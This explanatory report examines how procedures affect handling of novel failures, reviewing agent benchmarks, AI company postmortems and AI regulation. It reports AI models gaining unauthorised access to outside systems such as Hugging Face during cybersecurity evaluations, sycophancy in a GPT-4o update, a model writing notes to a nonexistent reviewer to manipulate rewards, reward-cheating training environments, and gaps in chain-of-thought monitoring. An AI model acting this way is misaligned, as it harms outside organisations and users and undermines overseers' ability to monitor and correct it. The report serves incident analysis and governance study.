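Fine-tuning almost eliminated the gap for four of the five models. The training examples came from operating the same kind of system, so the exceptions may no longer have been very novel to the fine-tuned models. Mixtral improved at routine work and got worse at exceptions, as the strong claim predicts, but the decline was about three cases. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

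### Turning incidents into new rules

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests a system that responds to harmful incidents caused by AI agents and tries to prevent them from happening again. In the paper's example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. A written rule for this kind of incident requires the agent to delete the copy and check for others. The system then has the agent write a new rule that blocks any future plan to copy system files into such folders.

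Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. They gave 100 risky tasks to an agent that writes code, 100 to one that acts in a simulated home, and 50 to one that uses a web browser, and ran the tasks three times. The coding agent caused 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. Incidents fell from 67 to 5 to 2 for the home agent and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent.

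Because every round used the same tasks, these figures mostly measure whether AIR prevents repeats of earlier incidents. Nine rules were enough for all the coding agent's incidents, which is some evidence that the rules apply more widely. But Xiao and colleagues say that a qualitatively different risk usually needs another rule, which is close to the weak claim. To measure protection against new incidents, they would have to write the rules from one set of tasks and test them on another.

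It is hard to write rules for detecting incidents that are neither too specific nor too broad. Some of GPT-5's rules were so specific that they mentioned a metal fork in a microwave but missed other dangerous objects. Others covered microwaves and fire so broadly that they risked raising false alarms.

AIR also directly tests written responses to anticipated incidents. With instructions for containing the harm and recovering from it, the home agent dealt successfully with 92% of incidents and the browser agent with 98%. When the agents had to work out their own response, the home agent succeeded in 81% of incidents and the browser agent in 77%, and they took about 30% longer. So procedures written for the specific incident can still help a fairly recent model.

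### What the benchmarks leave out

*SOP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks that measures how well AI agents carry out written procedures. Experts wrote the procedures for 12 kinds of business, including healthcare and logistics. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks, while *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. The same paper suggests that the main obstacle is vague instructions, not complicated procedures. These results do not show whether an agent would notice that a clear procedure was wrong for the situation.

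*SREGym* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can be misled. It has agents diagnose and repair faults in live services, sometimes with unrelated disturbances added. Every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults when there were disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was investigating a disturbance. Repair rates fell less, because agents often checked their work and recovered from a wrong hypothesis. The agent that repaired the most faults ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could undo a failed repair and try again, a method that doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the fault.

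*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that benchmarks commonly insert one fault and tell the agent which components might be responsible. It recommends including incidents whose true cause is missing from that list, and crediting agents that recognise they lack evidence and call a human. Bi and colleagues excluded incidents with several faults and those whose cause was missing from the data, which made their scoring more reliable but removed some of the strangest cases. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), by contrast, lets faults overlap in a continuously running system.

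Some checks may help with faults that nobody has listed. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnoses by agents and found recurring mistakes, such as leaving decisive evidence unused. It also introduced a tool to counter these mistakes. On two other benchmarks, the tool improved accuracy in all 14 combinations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Like the airline drill for startled pilots, the tool addresses how the investigator works, not what has failed. This is evidence against the broadest form of the weak claim.

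### Agents in place of engineers

Several of the ways procedures might harm people don't apply to these agents. An agent has no career to protect, so it lacks the motive for compliance that concerns Dekker. Its skills don't fade between incidents, as Bainbridge feared an operator's would, because the model stays the same until someone retrains it. The agents' success therefore can't show that following runbooks for years is harmless to engineers. The time spent also differs, since SiriusHelper can search hundreds of procedures in seconds, while an engineer might lose half an hour.

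Agents are better suited to testing a document's immediate effect on its user. Researchers could test the same agent with no procedures, with a full set, and with a set missing only the procedure that fits the current fault. In the demonstration shop, they might delete the procedure for lost network data, keep the one for network delays, and then make the network lose data. The strong claim would be true of that agent and fault if the agent did worse with the incomplete set than with none, and the weak claim would be true if it did equally well with both. No benchmark appears to include this comparison yet.

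This experiment would be much easier to run with AI agents than with surgical teams, who would recognise a crisis the second time. Researchers could run each version hundreds of times, but they would still need many different faults, because repeating one fault shows only how the agent handles that one. They would also have to include current models, because Flow-of-Action's advantage held up badly. The results would not prove that the same is true of people, but they could show which kinds of ill-fitting procedure do the most damage, and researchers could test those first on engineers in a simulator.

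## Published accounts of failures in deployed AI systems

Until researchers run such experiments, the closest evidence of how AI companies cope with novel failures is the accounts the companies publish afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several detailed ones since 2025. These accounts show which checks a company had, who noticed the fault and what ended it. Some also show whether the checks simply missed the fault or gave people a reason to discount a warning, and only the second would support the strong claim.

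The companies chose which failures to write about and what to include, and a company that may face lawsuits has a reason to present a failure as hard to foresee. The writers also knew the outcome, so an early warning may look obvious to them even if it arrived among dozens of false ones. Companies have little reason to publish a postmortem about a fault that a routine check caught. The public would therefore hear about one failure whether a company's checks stopped 99 of 100 faulty updates or the company had no working checks and made a single faulty update.

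### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reviews every update in several ways. Automated evaluations score the updated model on mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations mainly test for harm that a malicious user could do with it. Experienced staff spend time talking to it, informally called a "vibe check". The company then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

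The launch evaluations for this update gave generally good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The danger was therefore well known, but the failure was novel in the sense that no launch check covered it.

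The A/B test was also less independent of the model's training than it looked. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to evaluate the update, so a model that has learned to win approval should do well on it even if its advice is poor.

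Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. This standard remedy worked even though every check had missed the symptom, but some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

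In this case, procedures did help people to discount a warning. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, the people deciding gave less weight to colleagues' unease than to numbers, and here the numbers measured the wrong thing. But the testers had tried the model only because the review process required it, so a company with no review might have launched the same update without hearing any doubts.

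OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If 5% of updates had a serious behavioural fault, and testers objected to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, they would object to 4 faulty and 19 sound updates out of every 100. Blocking every update they objected to would delay almost five sound updates for each faulty one. That might still be worthwhile, but under these assumptions the decision to launch looks less careless than it does in hindsight.

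OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, which guards against a repeat of the same fault. More broadly, it promised that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also said that volunteers might try some updates before general release. The company had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and it concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

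### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

OpenAI took only a few days to accept that its model had a problem, but Anthropic took several weeks in the summer of 2025, while users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The company had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks and released changes to canary groups first.

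On 5 August, the software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. The share started to rise on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. After one request went to a wrong server, the same person's next message was likely to go there too, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed no problem. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

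The early stage of this fault would have been hard to detect with a general evaluation. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, engineers would need about 3.9 million questions before the fault and as many after it began. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the score would fall by 1.6 points, and about 10,000 questions before and after would be enough. Counting the short requests that reached the long-text servers would have required no test questions, but someone would have had to think of doing it.

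On 25 August, a configuration error introduced a second bug. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious mistakes in code. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

An earlier workaround had been hiding the third bug. To write each word, a model calculates the probability of each possible next word and chooses among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. Its removal exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same question could produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Bainbridge warned that automatic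 controls could hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and the workaround had a similar effect for eight months.

Users began reporting problems in early August, long before any monitor detected them, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change was standard. They deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. They dealt with the third bug by rolling back the August change and replacing the shortcut with an exact calculation.

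Anthropic admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", which suggests that good scores made the complaints easier to discount. The load-balancing change was routine, which may also have kept engineers from suspecting it. But the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so engineers would have faced the same confusing reports even without any evaluations.

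One rule did make the failure harder to handle. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, which kept them from examining many of the bad answers. This supports the strong claim in a narrow sense, since the engineers might have found the bugs sooner without the rule, but users would have had less privacy.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a test for unexpected characters. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations, and these tools could help with faults nobody has listed.

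### Claude Code and its unusual users

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem about declining quality, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the software and instructions around the models, not in the models or the servers that ran them. The postmortem describes three changes that the company made in March and April 2026.

| Change and its purpose | Effect | In force |
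|---|---|---|
| Reduce the default amount of reasoning, to shorten long waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent to users | 4 March to 7 April |
| Delete old reasoning once when a user returns to a session after an hour, to save time and cost | The deletion recurred at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruct the model to keep its messages short | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation | 16 April to 20 April |

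Anthropic's internal tests had shown that reducing the amount of reasoning slightly lowered the model's intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company decided the trade was worthwhile, but its users disagreed. A longer checklist would not have helped, because the company had measured the right thing but misjudged what people wanted.

The deletion bug, by contrast, got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and regular use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms inside the company. According to InfoQ (2026), staff also used different versions of the software from the public, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3% drop caused by the instruction to be brief.

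Anthropic calls a session idle for over an hour a corner case. Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, reports having 11 such sessions open and estimates that he spends more time in them than in recently started ones. One enthusiastic programmer's habits can't show how common such use is, but they illustrate how a test can reflect its writers' idea of normal use.

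Users again reported the problem. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found a shift from researching problems first to editing code straight away. The symptoms she reported closely match the postmortem, though it does not confirm all her claims.

Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem. It had given the same explanation in 2025. If a company expects its tests to reveal a real fault, each clean result makes complaints look less credible. But the engineers kept investigating despite the clean results and took more than a week to find the cause, so the delay may be due more to the difficulty of reproducing the bug than to misplaced confidence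 in the tests.

The company did learn something from the earlier failures. It could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected, perhaps because of the evaluations it had added in 2025, although the company doesn't credit them. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and tested each change with a broader set of evaluations. These tests showed that the instruction to be brief was doing harm, and the engineers withdrew it within four days of its release.

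Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will go out gradually, after a trial period. Staff use could reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, provided staff use the product in as many ways as customers do.

Anthropic also checked whether its AI code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found it, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew that the code was faulty when they ran this test, and they do not report how many correct changes the same reviewer would have flagged.

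### OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in the previous year had given people worse answers, but this one harmed organisations outside the evaluations.

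OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the controls in place. The company ran the evaluations in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and left out the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. It also had chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct as the model works. This monitoring covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous.

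Staff saw several signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent access the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

An outage led staff to open a security incident on 5 July. They took the affected service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and notified the faulty software's supplier. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems took place between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, another alert prompted an investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluations that day. They linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

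OpenAI's procedures had produced warnings, and people had acted on some of them. The response of 5 July looks like a familiar security procedure, competently applied to a problem it only partly fitted. Staff repaired the software, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. In Rasmussen's account of Three Mile Island, operators similarly interpreted an unfamiliar event through the procedures they had.

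The decision of 27 June may be a purer case of discounting. Activity that would look alarming elsewhere might seem normal to someone who knows it comes from a hacking test. But OpenAI's account doesn't include the responders' reasons, and judging whether the decision was unreasonable at the time would require knowing how many similar alerts had proved harmless. A company without a security team would have had no alert to assess and would have made no repairs in early July.

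OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because investigators made the software better at recognising this kind of behaviour after learning what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Other research stayed paused until it met stricter security requirements.

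The company now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. It is revising its incident response plan to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

Under another new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff would now need a reason to continue after such an alert, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The rule should help with novel failures because it applies even when nobody can explain the alert. It also protects an engineer who halts expensive work on weak evidence, which addresses Dekker's concern about the fear of blame. The amount of disruption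 depends on false alarms. If the software raised 20 severe alerts a month and staff could not clear five of them in time, they would have to pause work five times, and might come under pressure to clear alerts too readily.

### Where OpenAI's rules stand now

On 20 September, within a month of the procedures being revised, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This was a far more cautious response than in June, when staff let a single evaluation continue. The new rules may not fully explain the difference, since by September the company also knew what a missed warning could lead to.

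During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents search its research systems for ways out. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during a pilot review. One could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in October the groups said they had not verified the patches.

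On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, the environments for training the most advanced models no longer have a live internet connection, and a central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command. That speed helps once someone has decided to stop a job, but it would have made no difference on 27 June.

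ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will also examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. They may receive access to source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of whether models behave as intended. If the assessors can publish their findings, readers will depend less on what OpenAI says about itself.

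The State of California already disputes that account. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" matters for the strong claim, because people can only ignore a sign they have noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also said that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its technical report, however, OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July and says it informed Hugging Face the next day.

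*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, OpenAI's main failing was a lack of ordinary safeguards, and the case is weak evidence of the danger of relying on procedures. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested either side's claim.

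### An internet connection that nobody checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A simple routine check might have prevented this. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

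Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem, as would watching the logs in real time.

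One checklist item telling staff to confirm that the test environment could not reach the internet would probably have prevented the failure. Each company may have assumed that the other had done this, just as staff in Leveson's hospital case assumed that someone else had dealt with the missing drug. The failure counts as novel because no check existed, but it would not have been hard to foresee. A company whose novel failures are mostly of this kind needs more procedures, and the strong claim is no reason to avoid adding them.

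The earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations. With six affected runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Once staff knew what to look for, they began the review on 23 July, halted all cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day.

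Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Earlier that year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies had focused mostly on places they considered more dangerous, which is the risk Wildavsky saw in preparing for a list of predicted hazards.

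Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

Anthropic asked its partners to isolate cybersecurity evaluations from the internet by default and to check the isolation before each evaluation. It also asked them to confirm that every task has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task often tries other ways to do it. Partners should state clearly what is out of bounds and have a monitor alert a person and end any run that crosses those limits. In Anthropic's own evaluations, new software blocks attempts to leave the test environment and ends the task.

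Anthropic has since acknowledged that nothing in its pre-release audits suggested misconduct this severe. It has added evaluations for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Like the launch questions Google writes after an outage, these evaluations mainly guard against a repeat of a past failure, and Anthropic expects that future incidents may have different causes.

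The August post also mentions a fault that staff caught early. In February, they noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to manipulate its rewards, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Anthropic might never have published this without the later incidents, and similar successes may be missing from the public record.

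The post gives another example of people discounting warnings. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer.

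This resembles alert fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the reviewers were overworked or the flags were often wrong. The procedure gave reviewers an approved way to close a warning, but without the monitors they might never have received one. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should remove more flawed environments but will probably also delay more sound ones.

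## What laws, standards and company policies require

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their own procedures after the 2026 incidents and can rewrite them again. Legislators and standards bodies have been setting procedures that companies can't change so easily. Some of these laws and standards list known hazards. Others prescribe a process and leave whoever follows it to identify the hazards, and a few require companies to look for hazards nobody has listed. This last requirement matters most for novel failures, but it will be the hardest for inspectors to check.

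### Monitoring plans under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or a safety component of a medical device. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider of such a system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan.

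Article 72 requires a monitoring process but specifies no metrics or alert thresholds. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Another of these requirements is the risk management system in Article 9, under which the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and evaluate any others that emerge from the monitoring data. This duty to search for new hazards is weak because the provider looks only in data it has chosen to collect. A provider that tracked accuracy alone would have missed the shrinking diversity of outputs that Bajaj described.

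Ordinary practice may fall short of even this. Jönsson and colleagues cite a review which found that most monitoring covers technical measures such as speed and accuracy but neglects fairness and privacy. If a company presented its existing dashboards as a monitoring plan, the plan would cover little related to fundamental rights.

The Act originally let the European Commission impose one template on every monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, removed that power so that providers could tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A compulsory template would have made plans easier to compare, but it might also have given every provider the same blind spots. That could still happen if companies without specialists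 copy the voluntary template.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026, while the requirements for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus does not list the monitoring duty in Article 72 as postponed. But it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those later dates.

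The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a provider could avoid writing a monitoring plan by leaving an old design unchanged, even as the people and data around it change.

### Which incidents companies must report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The requirement starts to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the article's aims.

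*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European rules with American ones. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents".

| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
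| EU, Article 73 | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European definition depends on the harm, whatever its cause, so it can cover a failure that nobody imagined, as a symptom-based procedure can. Its weakness is that it applies only after somebody has been harmed. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the evaluation when the alert came on 27 June 2026, Hugging Face would have escaped the intrusion, and OpenAI might have had nothing to report. Yet other companies could have learned much the same lesson from that near miss as they did from the attack.

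OpenAI's models fall under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

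California's definition is slightly broader, because one of its four categories can apply before anyone is hurt. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other three cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so it is unclear how the last category would apply to a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

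The Hugging Face attack fits these categories badly. Published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so only the deception category seems a likely match, and that category excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but not deception of its own staff, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies. OpenAI's responders had a similar difficulty in July.

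New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. With a shared definition, companies don't have to classify the same event twice, but both states will miss the same kinds of event.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It describes results an organisation should achieve under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Of these documents, it most directly requires a search for new hazards. An organisation that follows it should regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, drawing on how its systems perform in use. It should also have procedures for responding to previously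 unknown risks and a way to switch off a system whose results depart from its intended use. As with Mace's generic mitigations, an engineer can switch a system off without knowing what has gone wrong.

The framework does not specify how to look for unanticipated risks. A company could claim to follow it by paying a team to read conversations and look for anything unusual, or just by stating in its policy that it will watch for such risks.

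ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It has much the same structure as the quality standard behind the ISO 9000 certificates that Benner and Tushman counted. The organisation sets its own AI policy, assesses risks at planned intervals and when something significant changes, decides what to monitor, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons. Outside auditors can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

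The standard mainly sets a process, with a reference list attached, so an audit against it can have the weakness that Power described. Auditors would learn more by asking which risks the company has added since the last audit, and how many of them its own staff found before an incident exposed them.

A company can also adopt such a system too early. In workshops with companies and public agencies, Jönsson and colleagues found that highly centralised organisations might invest heavily in general frameworks and governance but get little value from them because they had few concrete uses for AI. Less mature organisations got quick results from single projects but then struggled to expand. Those that matured successfully alternated between projects and frameworks, using early projects to shape the shared rules. Feldman and Pentland would expect this, since people who write a routine before anyone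 has done the work have no experience to draw on.

### Assigning responsibility and changing behaviour

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Every signatory must assess the hazards listed in the code, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and look for others.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the code requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture" in which they take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

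The Commission's report gives a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, but only priorities for resources and culture. The Commission concentrates on responsibilities because it considers that measure the least clear, but they are also much easier to check. An inspector can read an organisation chart in an afternoon, but it won't show whether an engineer with the authority to stop an expensive training run would do so at three in the morning because of one odd alert.

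A written requirement cannot establish what people will do with it. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. To learn how people act on a rule, a regulator would need other evidence, such as unannounced drills, records of who halted what and why, and interviews with staff whose warnings led to no action.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned how companies monitor models already on the market. Companies risk fines if their answers are incomplete or misleading. They will presumably respond mostly with more documents, but if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

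Employees can also tell the Office what the documents leave out. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A reviewer at an AI company who saw colleagues dismissing correct warnings could use it. She would first have to decide that her unease was worth reporting to a regulator, which the testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off probably would not have done. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

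Companies sometimes report incidents without being forced to. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2026 incidents to the Commission before making them public. These reports came just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Both incidents were serious and certain to attract attention, so the reports are weak evidence of how companies will treat smaller or more ambiguous incidents.

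### Near misses, thresholds and user reports

Sidhu and colleagues think the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting is a significant gap. They point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. That would reveal harms that add up even though each one looks trivial, but it would also create more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports.

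The form of a report affects whether it can describe a new kind of failure. The Commission asks early on what went wrong and what probably caused it, and leaves the root cause for a final report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes detailed categories from the start. Categories make reports easier to count, but they become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Open questions can leave room for new kinds of failure, but they also let a hurried company write almost nothing.

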